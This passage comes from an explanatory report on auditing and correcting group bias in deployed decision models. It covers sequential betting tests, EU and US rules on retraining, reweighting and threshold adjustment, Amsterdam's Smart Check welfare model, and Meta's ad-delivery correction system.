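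The test shows that the arithmetic works as intended on a smooth, steady change. It is weak evidence about real systems, whose gaps jump around from week to week. All five models flagged during the drift also came from the same law-school data.

### Auditing fairness by betting

A sequential test keeps the chance of a false alarm fixed however often the auditor looks. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one in terms of an imaginary bettor who suspects that a model treats two groups differently. She starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, she bets on the model's decisions about one person from each group, and her wealth is multiplied by

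1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B)

A decision counts as 1 if the model selects the person and 0 if it doesn't. The stake, λ, can be positive or negative, depending on which group the auditor expects the model to favour. She has to choose it before seeing the decisions.

With λ at 0.25, her wealth grows by a quarter when the model selects only the person from A, and shrinks by a quarter when it selects only the person from B. Otherwise it stays the same. If the selection rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely, so her wealth does not grow on average. If the model selects 36% of A and 24% of B, gains are more common than losses, and she will typically reach 20 after about 180 rounds.

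If the bettor's wealth reaches 20, we can reject equality at the 5% level. Suppose that 10% of audits of fair models reached 20, and the bettor stopped each time she did. Her average wealth across all audits would then be at least 2, but a fair game cannot raise the average above her starting wealth of 1. So at most 5% of audits of fair models can reach 20, whether she checks once a year or after every decision. For a different significance level, α, the target is 1/α.

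In practice, a formula sets each stake from the results so far. The first stake is zero, and the stakes grow if one group keeps doing better. The test will eventually detect any gap that persists, but a gap half as large takes somewhat more than four times as long to detect.

The guarantee still holds after retraining because each bet depends only on earlier decisions. The test checks the claim that the rates were equal at every point, under every version. An alarm does not show which version had unequal rates, so the auditor has to find that in the log. The test can also miss a gap that soon closes.

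A long audit that tests for perfect equality would eventually reject it over a trivial gap, so Chugg and colleagues offer a version that tolerates a gap of up to ε. The bettor plays two games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtracts ε from the difference each time. Because she has two chances to win, the threshold for each game rises from 20 to 40.

The alarms give very different results on the same problem. In the table, the model selects 36% of group A and 24% of group B, the owner allows a gap of 10 percentage points, and the model makes 200 decisions on each group per week.

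| Alarm | When it goes off |
|---|---|
| Whole 95% confidence interval above 10 points | About a 6% chance in any given week |
| Cumulative sum above 0.10 | Week 11, if the measured gap is 12 points every week |
| Betting against exact equality | Typically towards the end of week 1, with a well-chosen stake |
| Betting against a gap of up to 10 points | Typically around week 38, with a well-chosen stake |

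An owner can easily show that the model treats the groups differently, but will find it much harder to show that a gap of 12 points exceeds a limit of 10. The owner could use the cumulative sum as an early warning, the confidence interval to report the size of the gap, and the betting test when a formal finding is needed.

Chugg and colleagues used credit, census and insurance data to compare their betting test with an ordinary test that an auditor repeats on each new batch at the same significance level. In the few cases where the ordinary test was faster, it raised a false alarm more than half the time. Halving the permitted risk of a false alarm at each check usually made the ordinary test slower than the betting test. When an experiment replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, its false alarm rate still sometimes exceeded the 10% limit the researchers had set, because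 the ordinary test assumes that the data do not change over time.

To monitor false positive rates this way, the bettor can use only people whose outcome turned out to be negative, so she has to wait for outcomes. Researchers have since applied related methods to calibration as well as fairness, according to *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026). *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to auditors who choose each new test case based on earlier results.

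### Which updates preserve an audited gap

An auditor might try to determine in advance which updates are safe, instead of testing every version afterwards. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider an owner whose model has passed an audit of its selection-rate gap and who wants to change to another type of model, such as from a simple formula to a random forest. The auditor knows the new type of model and has a sample of people with the old model's decisions, and must find models of the new type with the same gap.

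An earlier proposal by Yan and Zhang required a new model to give the same answers as the old one on a set of test records. That set is so informative that a model that matches on it is almost certainly the old model, which means the owner can barely change anything. Ajarra and Basu require only that the gap between selection rates stay the same, so individual decisions can change.

A weak audit finds one suitable model, and a strong audit finds all of them. Both are possible with enough data if the owner is choosing from a finite list of models. For a weak audit, the number of records needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from a thousand candidates to a million raises that number by only about 60% at a 5% risk of error.

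Most types of model have infinitely many possible settings, and a weak audit of these is possible only if their SP dimension (for statistical parity) is finite. For example, a flexible model could accept or reject three people, two from group A and one from group B, in eight different ways. But those eight patterns produce only five different gaps between the groups' acceptance rates: −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100 percentage points. The SP dimension counts only patterns that produce different gaps, so it is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of a model type's flexibility, which counts all patterns.

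Certification is impossible when the VC dimension is infinite. Models of this type can produce any pattern of decisions on any number of people, so one could match the audited gap on every record in the sample and still treat everyone else quite differently. Ajarra and Basu note that practical models have a finite VC dimension. It can still be very large, in which case the auditor needs a lot of data.

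This limit applies to approving a whole type of model in advance. Once the owner has chosen a particular version, an auditor can always estimate its gap from a new random sample. The theory also assumes that the population stays the same, so an approved update can still develop a larger gap when different people apply.

The experiments used COMPAS and student-performance data and started with a simple model, which the owner then replaced with a neural network or a random forest. The paper reports that the error in the estimated gap stayed below 0.005, but its summary for 1,000 records gives errors of 0.023 for COMPAS and 0.008 for the student data.

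### Legal duties after a model changes

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address any feedback loops that remain.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider that expects to retrain every quarter therefore has good reason to include its retraining method and release limits in that documentation.

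Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written monitoring plan. According to Recital 155, as reproduced by AI Act Explorer, this monitoring is key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Article 15 and the other requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The amendment did not change the 2 August 2026 starting date of Articles 43 and 72, but these articles can have little effect before the later dates because the rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed. The European Commission must publish guidance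 on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

Systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendment does not specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. If it does not, an employer could keep using and retraining an old hiring model for years without meeting the new requirements. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

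The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283. The draft has no special legal status, but if the EU publishes a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Delays in preparing standards were one reason for postponing the EU AI Act's requirements.

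The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's approach sets a maximum gap between groups, so the company proposes the limits in its plan.

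Colorado's AI law took the same approach when it passed in 2024. It required organisations using high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact every year and within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification". Changes from a system's continued learning did not count if the initial assessment and the technical documentation had covered them. In 2025, lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. Because they have already changed the law once, organisations operating in Colorado should check the version now in force before relying on the 2024 terms.

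## Correcting the training data, the target or the decision threshold

When a release check or an alarm reveals a gap between groups, the right correction depends on where the gap comes from and how much of the system the owner controls.

| Situation | Remedy | What the owner needs | At the next retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction target is a poor measure of the goal | Change the target | Records of a better outcome | The remedy lasts while the new outcome is recorded in the same way |
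| Refused people have no outcomes | Accept some of them at random | Control over decisions | Random acceptance has to continue |
| The records link group and outcome in a misleading way | Reweight the records | Training data with group membership | The owner recalculates the weights |
| The model treats the groups too differently | Constrain training | The training code, and data with group membership | The constraint applies again, but the gap may differ |
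| The owner cannot retrain the model | Adjust thresholds | Scores, and usually each person's group | The owner sets new thresholds |
| Several models predict about equally well | Choose the one with the smallest gap | The ability to train and compare many models | The owner repeats the search |

The wrong remedy can hide a problem. The health-care tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used cost as its target. Reweighting the records could have raised Black patients' scores, but the tool would still have ranked patients by expected spending, so the extra places might not have gone to the sickest. Only changing the target fixes that. A new target also tends to outlast retraining, because every later version learns to predict it. It can still go wrong if record-keeping changes, such as when one hospital starts to diagnose chronic conditions more thoroughly than another.

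### Accepting some people at random

A lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused, a problem called selective labels. The most direct remedy is to approve a random few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and record whether they repay.

Suppose a lender that refuses 20,000 applicants a year accepts 400 of them by lottery. A quarter of the 400 default, losing the lender $3,000 each, and the rest bring in $400 each. The lender loses $300,000 on the defaults and earns $120,000 on the other loans, so the experiment costs $180,000. The lender learns that about 25% of the people it refuses would default, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If only 80 of the 400 belong to group B, the margin for that group is more than 9 points.

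The lender can reduce the cost by accepting more people from just below the cut-off, where defaults are probably rarer. Of 20,000 applicants below the cut-off, it might accept 3% of the 10,000 with the highest scores and 1% of the rest. Each person accepted from the upper half then represents about 33 applicants, and each person from the lower half represents 100, so the lender has to weight their records by those numbers in training and in audits. Every applicant needs some chance of acceptance, because weighting can't correct for a kind of applicant who never appears in the data.

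Smaller loans would also limit the losses. But a small loan is easier to repay, so the results may not apply to full-sized ones.

In this example, the experiment also leaves 100 people with a debt they could not repay and a worse credit record. At the benefits office, the equivalent experiment would be to investigate claims at random. With the base rates in the earlier table, 500 random investigations would include about 425 people who had done nothing wrong. Courts could hardly release defendants by lottery, but when they assign cases to judges at random, researchers can compare lenient judges with strict ones to learn something about defendants whom the strict judges would have detained.

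Random acceptance has to continue after retraining, because each version of the model rejects different people. The owner also has to mark the randomly accepted cases in the log, because otherwise nobody can weight them correctly later.

### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting gives training records different weights so that group and outcome are less associated in the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* traces the technique to Kamiran and Calders, who published it in 2012. The usual formula is

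weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group, label)

P(group) is the group's share of the records, P(label) is the share with a given outcome, and P(group, label) is the share with both.

Suppose a company has records on 600 people from group A and 400 from group B, and 180 people in group A and 220 in group B have a positive label, such as a promotion. Group A makes up 60% of the records, and positives make up 40%. If group and label were unrelated, 24% of the records would be positives from group A (0.6 × 0.4). The actual share is 18%, so each positive record from group A gets a weight of 0.24 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 1.33.

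| | Records | Weight | Records × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 180 | 1.33 | 240 |
| Group A, negative | 420 | 0.86 | 360 |
| Group B, positive | 220 | 0.73 | 160 |
| Group B, negative | 180 | 1.33 | 240 |

Before weighting, 30% of group A and 55% of group B had positive labels. After weighting, the rate is 40% in both groups (240 of 600 and 160 of 400), and the weighted total is still 1,000. In training, an error on a record with a weight of 1.33 counts a third more than an error on a record with a weight of 1. An input that helped prediction only because it revealed people's group now helps much less.

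The owner needs to know group membership in the training data but not when the model makes decisions. If the training software does not accept weights, the owner can get a similar effect by resampling, which means repeating some records and dropping others.

Equal rates in the weighted data do not guarantee equal selection rates. Inputs that predict the label within each group still influence the model, and one group may have more favourable values on them. The weights also do not correct individual records, so if a manager unfairly denied someone a promotion, that person's record still has a negative label.

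If the original difference was real, reweighting can make the scores less accurate. In the example, the model learns from data in which 40% of each group succeed, although the true rates are 30% for group A and 55% for group B. If the inputs reveal which group a person belongs to, the model's probabilities will tend to be too high for group A and too low for group B.

Old weights can also overcorrect. Suppose that by the next retraining only 180 of the 400 people in group B have positive labels, while group A's figures stay the same. With the old weights, group B's positive rate would be 31% and group A's would still be 40%, even though group B's rate is higher in the actual records. The owner therefore has to recalculate the weights from each new set of records.

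A narrower gap in reweighted or resampled data is also weak evidence that the correction worked. Narla cites research by Sariola and colleagues on hiring data that had been resampled to equalize base rates. There appeared to be parity by the usual measures, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from audit studies, a form of paired test.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

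Amsterdam tried reweighting on a model that screened applications for welfare. The city started designing the system, called Smart Check, in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over an algorithm used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Nearly 35,000 parents had been wrongly accused, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias.

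Amsterdam gave the newsroom Lighthouse Reports its code and documents, and ran the journalists' tests on data it could not legally share. The newsroom's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model and the results.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the readable type of model described earlier. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. Smart Check labelled applications that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy".

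A flag did not stop a payment automatically. One employee checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in a public register of algorithms. But investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so a wrong flag could harm even applicants who eventually received the money.

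The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so any bias in their choices could affect the model. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training records were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the original model.

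| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged) | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

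The city chose to equalize the false positive share so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that metric too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

The drawback of that choice is that the false positive share depends on how many people in a group have nothing wrong with their applications. The table's figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones had nothing wrong with theirs. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. The difference between the measures matters less among ordinary applicants, most of whom have nothing wrong with their applications.

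### From reweighting to the pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. According to the Pulitzer Center, men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

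The data scientists then reweighted the training records by nationality. They gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among investigation-worthy cases, and did the reverse among the other cases. This nearly closed the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western nationalities. The city did not try to correct any other gap.

Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew. The gap in false discovery rates also widened, as one would expect if the model stopped flagging the weakest non-Dutch cases, since the remaining non-Dutch flags would be right even more often. A model that predicts better can narrow several gaps at once, as the benefits-office example showed, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. However, reweighting adds no new information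 about applicants.

Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, also criticized the correction. He warned that balancing the results by migration background could leave a bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. In March 2022, a council representing benefit recipients had asked the city to stop, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

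The city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023. It ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the city's register. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. In earlier tests, it had seemed 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

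The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. Caseworkers took over again, although the city's own analysis had found them biased. The register entry lists the model as "out of use" but still includes the claim, written for the pilot, that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process.

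### Why the bias may have reversed

The training data are an obvious possible cause. The weights balanced nationality and outcome among people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, who were very different from ordinary applicants. A correction calculated for one population can be too strong for another, as the example with old weights showed.

But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the reweighted model had looked fair on applications from 2021 and 2022. Applicants may have changed by 2023, and the earlier test may also have missed some errors. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigators rechecked the applications that the original model had flagged. The reweighted model would have flagged some other people, and if nobody had checked their applications, the city could not have known how many of those flags were wrong.

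The threshold was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports infers this from the large number of false positives, and notes that raising it would have been easy. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction.

Reweighting by nationality could have affected women indirectly, for example if the proportion of women differed between nationalities. The labels may also have contributed, since investigators had to judge whether each flag was justified. If they judged women's applications differently in the pilot, the measured gap would have changed even if the model had not.

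The difference between women and men could also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 of each. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the margin of error would be about 3 points, more than the 2.2-point difference. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, the margin would be about 4.1 points, slightly less than the 4.4-point difference.

The city could have narrowed down the causes by running the original model, the reweighted model and the caseworkers' usual process on the same pilot applications, and by investigating a random sample of unflagged ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the two could not be compared, but the Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test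 data, and some of its later figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report.

Amsterdam's Smart Check model shows that a correction can pass a test on past cases and fail on new ones within about a year. This is one model, which the city retrained once and then tested in one short pilot. Smart Check did not keep learning from its own decisions, so the case is not evidence about feedback or online learning.

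### Constraining training

A developer can also build the correction into training. Ordinary training minimises prediction loss. Constrained training either sets a limit on the gap or adds a penalty for it:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × gap

The developer chooses λ, which determines how much accuracy can be lost in exchange for a smaller gap. Suppose one version of the model has a loss of 0.300 and a gap of 0.14, and another has a loss of 0.310 and a gap of 0.05. Training minimizes the loss plus λ times the gap. If λ is 0.05, the totals are 0.307 and 0.3125, so training selects the first version. If λ is 0.2, the totals are 0.328 and 0.320, so it selects the second.

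Another approach is adversarial debiasing, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. The developer trains two models together. The first makes the predictions, and the second, called the adversary, is trained to infer each person's group from them. The first model is penalized when the adversary succeeds, so it learns to make predictions that reveal less about group membership.

Both approaches need group data and control over the training process. Narla points out that many organisations lack that control, because a vendor retrains the model on its own schedule or provides only the predictions.

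A constraint in the training code applies again at every retraining. But λ sets only how heavily a gap is penalized, so if new data make it harder to predict well without a large gap, the same λ will allow a larger one. A model can also meet a strict limit on its training data and exceed it among new applicants. The hiring vendor pymetrics constrained its models in training, but the Stanford team still found adverse impact.

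### Adjusting thresholds

Threshold adjustment changes the score that triggers a decision without changing the model. A new threshold shared by everyone changes how many people the model selects, and can also widen or narrow the gap between groups' selection rates. Setting a separate threshold for each group gives much finer control over that gap. If a threshold of 60 selects 30% of group A but only 20% of group B, the owner can lower group B's threshold until it selects 30% of that group too.

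Sometimes no threshold gives exactly the right rate, because many people have the same score. Suppose the target is to select 30% of group B, but a threshold of 55 selects 35% and a threshold of 60 selects 25%. The owner can reach 30% by applying one of the two thresholds to each person at random, with equal probability. Equalized odds often requires this mixing, because a single threshold per group may not match both error rates at once.

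When thresholds are randomized, two people in the same group with the same score can receive different decisions. Randomness also makes decisions hard to reproduce. Narla found that results changed between identical runs because the software for adjusting thresholds introduced randomness of its own. An owner should log the threshold applied to each person, because otherwise nobody can explain the decision if that person appeals.

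An organisation can adjust thresholds without access to the training data or the model's internals, so this is the easiest remedy for a product bought from a vendor. It is also the least durable. If a new version of the model raises every score in group B by five points, the old thresholds will select too many people from that group. Recalibration alone can have the same effect.

### Narla's tests

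Narla tested threshold adjustment on data from criminal justice, income prediction, law-school admissions, two kinds of lending, health care and education. The models were random forests, logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs) and gradient boosting (which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones). In each case, software chose thresholds meant to equalize selection rates.

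The gap shrank in nine of the 14 cases where it was initially above 20 percentage points, and in two of the three where it was between 5 and 20 points. It grew in three of the four cases where it was initially below 5 points.

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 35.1 points | 3.0 points |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 | 71.4 |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 | 37.3 |
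| Student results, random forest | 23.5 | 36.3 |
| Consumer loans, gradient boosting | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Agricultural loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 | 3.1 |

Most of the failures among the large gaps were measurement problems. In COMPAS and the census data, groups with very few people determined the result. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap fell from 38.5 to 18.7 points in COMPAS and from 30.2 to 7.8 points in the census data. With those groups excluded, 13 of the 14 large gaps shrank.

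The random forest for student results was the exception. The software had set the thresholds using the same records that had trained the model. A random forest fits those records almost perfectly, so its scores for them are very different from its scores for new people. When Narla set the thresholds on records held back from training, the gap fell to 0.7 points. Owners should always set thresholds this way, although it helped the other two types of model less.

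The original tally also counts some evidence twice. Five of the 14 cases come from two evaluations that use the same law-school data. Leaving out one of these evaluations gives 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which is left out.

The gap grew after adjustment in three of four cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that adjustment harms models that are already nearly fair. One of the three gaps grew only from 1.8 to 1.9 points, and all three stayed below 4. A gap close to zero has little room to shrink, so random variation will tend to increase it. None of the four cases involved a protected attribute. The consumer loan cases compared income bands, and the agricultural loan cases compared types of business. The results are still a good reason to measure the gap before adjusting a model.

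Narrowing the gap between groups can also harm the group the adjustment is meant to help. Before adjustment, the gradient-boosting model for consumer loans predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income band as for the highest. Afterwards, the rates were almost equal, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every band, up from under 4%. The true rate was 20%. A lender that relied on the new predictions would turn away far more people, including in the lowest income band. Narla notes that part of this change came from the software, which chose thresholds that give equal importance to finding defaulters and finding people who repay, while the original models used a standard cut-off.

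All of these tests used stored datasets, so they do not show how long an adjustment lasts in a live system.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can be equally accurate overall but make their mistakes on different people. A developer can therefore train many versions with different inputs, settings and random starting points, discard those that predict noticeably worse than the best, and choose the remaining model with the smallest gap between groups.

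Narla's law-school results suggest that the accuracy lost to threshold adjustment can depend heavily on the choice of model. The adjustment shrank gaps by 96% to 97% in three types of model, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points with gradient boosting and 14.8 with logistic regression, compared with only 1.0 with the random forest.

In a large search, the smallest measured gap is probably too low, because random error helps determine which model comes out lowest. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 8 points, and measures each gap with an independent error of typically 2 points. The smallest measured gap will be about 3 points. The effect is smaller if the lender tests all the models on the same people, because the errors are then partly shared, but the lender should still measure the chosen model's gap again on new records before relying on it.

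The search also must be repeated after retraining, since last quarter's best model may not be the best on new data. But if the lender switches models often, it could accept an applicant in March and refuse them in June because it had moved to a different, equally accurate model.

As described earlier, the outcome of a US employment case can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative was available. The Supreme Court has described a similar test for housing, under which the alternative must serve the defendant's legitimate needs. Neither test specifies how much accuracy an organisation must give up. A developer will find it easier to justify its choice if it records the accuracy and gap of each model it considered.

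### Why separate thresholds are legally risky

Suppose a bank requires a score of 600 from applicants in group B but 620 from those in group A. It would refuse an applicant from group A who scores 610 but accept one from group B with the same score, which is close to the definition of disparate treatment.

A serious argument for separate thresholds is that they can treat people with equal risk equally. If a score of 600 in group B reflects the same chance of repayment as 620 in group A, a single threshold holds group B to a stricter standard. But with separate thresholds, the bank would still be deciding by group membership, which disparate-treatment law restricts.

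Employment law is more explicit. When Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991, it also barred employers from using different cut-off scores, or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests, on the basis of any attribute that Title VII protects. An employer that sets separate thresholds for different groups on a hiring model's scores therefore takes a considerable legal risk.

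Reweighting, constrained training and a search for alternatives are safer because they use group membership only in development. Every applicant then faces the same model and threshold. These methods may still carry legal risk. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that balancing outcomes by race is itself discrimination. It relies on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which objected to employers evaluating the racial outcomes of their policies and then making decisions because of those outcomes. A critic could raise the same objection to a lender that chooses a model because it narrows a racial gap. But Scalia wrote only for himself, and the statement does not discuss how developers correct models.

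A new prediction target is easier to defend, because the owner can justify it without mentioning any group. A hospital that wants to help sick patients has a good reason to predict illness instead of cost. Random acceptance doesn't depend on group membership either, unless the owner deliberately samples more people from one group.

### US federal policy on disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. Most of the agencies that matter to users of machine learning have since acted on the order.

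In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the disparate-impact test from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had interpreted the act the same way in June. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. In August, the Federal Trade Commission said that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims "in any context" but would still pursue intentional discrimination in lending. It acknowledged that some courts have allowed disparate-impact claims under the act. According to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, states or consumer groups will probably challenge the bureau's rule, and California, Massachusetts and New Jersey still have strict rules.

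The EEOC plans to withdraw the 1978 employment guidelines and has sent the plan to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion on Title VII has made employers less sure whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias.

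In January, the federal housing department proposed dropping its disparate-impact rule (HUD, 2026). The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so people could still bring them without the rule. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that these claims would be harder to pursue, because courts would have to work out the details themselves.

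The change may matter most in programmes that receive federal money, which Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers. The Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact provisions in December 2025 (the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*). The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026)) and the Education Department in July (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)). The health department has issued a similar rule (KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026)). Private individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so they cannot take over the enforcement these agencies have given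 up. A patient harmed by a tool like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied would need evidence of intent or a claim under another federal or state law.

An organisation that stops measuring group differences because federal agencies have lost interest would still face state law and private suits over hiring and housing. It would also find it harder to notice disparate treatment, which these agencies all still regard as illegal.

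## Continuous correction of a live system in Meta's housing advertisements

The corrections described so far change a model, its training data or its thresholds, and most need repeating after retraining. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, instead kept the models that help decide who sees a housing ad and added a system that repeatedly measures each ad's audience and adjusts who sees the ad next. This system compensates for bias in ad delivery without removing its source.

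### The 2022 settlement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, such as all adults near a city. The budget rarely covers everyone, so Meta's software picks who sees the ad, a step called ad delivery. Delivery can favour one group even if the advertiser's choices are neutral. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an ad, even when advertisers cannot target by sex, age or ZIP code.

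Restricting advertisers' choices had not solved the problem. Meta agreed to limit targeting for housing ads in a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance. It also replaced its tool for finding people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. An audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues still found demographic bias in the new version, Special Ad Audience.

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case within a week. The Justice Department's web page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, summarises the complaint and the terms. The government alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics that the act protects. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the act, and stopped using Special Ad Audience for housing ads. It also agreed to build what became the Variance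 Reduction System (VRS).

Meta launched VRS for US housing ads in January 2023 and extended it to US employment and credit ads that October, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). The settlement did not require the extension.

### How the system adjusts delivery

Whenever Meta can show someone an ad, it runs an auction among the ads that target that person. The ad with the highest total value wins:

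total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bid for each person.

Suppose an ad for a flat has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05. The model predicts a 2% chance that a man will click on it and a 1% chance that a woman will, so the ad's value is 0.25 for him and 0.15 for her. If the best competing ad has a value of 0.18 for each of them, only the man sees the ad for the flat. VRS can multiply the bid for the woman by 1.5, which raises the ad's value for her to 0.20, so she sees it too. The model still predicts a 1% chance that she will click.

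VRS repeats these steps while an ad runs:

1. Count the ad's impressions, meaning the number of times Meta has shown it, by sex and estimated race. Sex comes from users' profiles and race from BISG, the estimate based on surname and place of residence.
2. Add random noise to the counts to protect privacy.
3. Compare each group's share of the impressions with its share of the eligible audience.
4. In later auctions, raise or lower the bid to bring the shares closer together.

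A trained module chooses the direction of each adjustment by predicting which one will reduce the difference. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the module receives the latest comparison and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race. This can work only if the summary contains information related to sex and race, so the correction depends on proxies.

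VRS measures each ad afresh, so it can respond when Meta retrains the underlying models. It also has an advantage over most of the systems in earlier sections because Meta knows immediately who has seen an ad.

But the correction has to start early. Suppose an ad will have 2,000 impressions, the eligible audience is half men, and the first 500 impressions go 40% to men. To reach half overall, the ad needs to deliver 53% of the remaining impressions to men. If men's share stays at 40% and the correction starts only after 1,500 impressions, 80% of the rest would have to go to men. In the tests by Imana and colleagues, VRS began to take effect after a few hours. Balancing the total also doesn't help the particular men who missed the ad earlier.

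### What the system counts as equal

The settlement measures the difference between the eligible and actual audiences with a figure it calls variance, which is not the variance of ordinary statistics:

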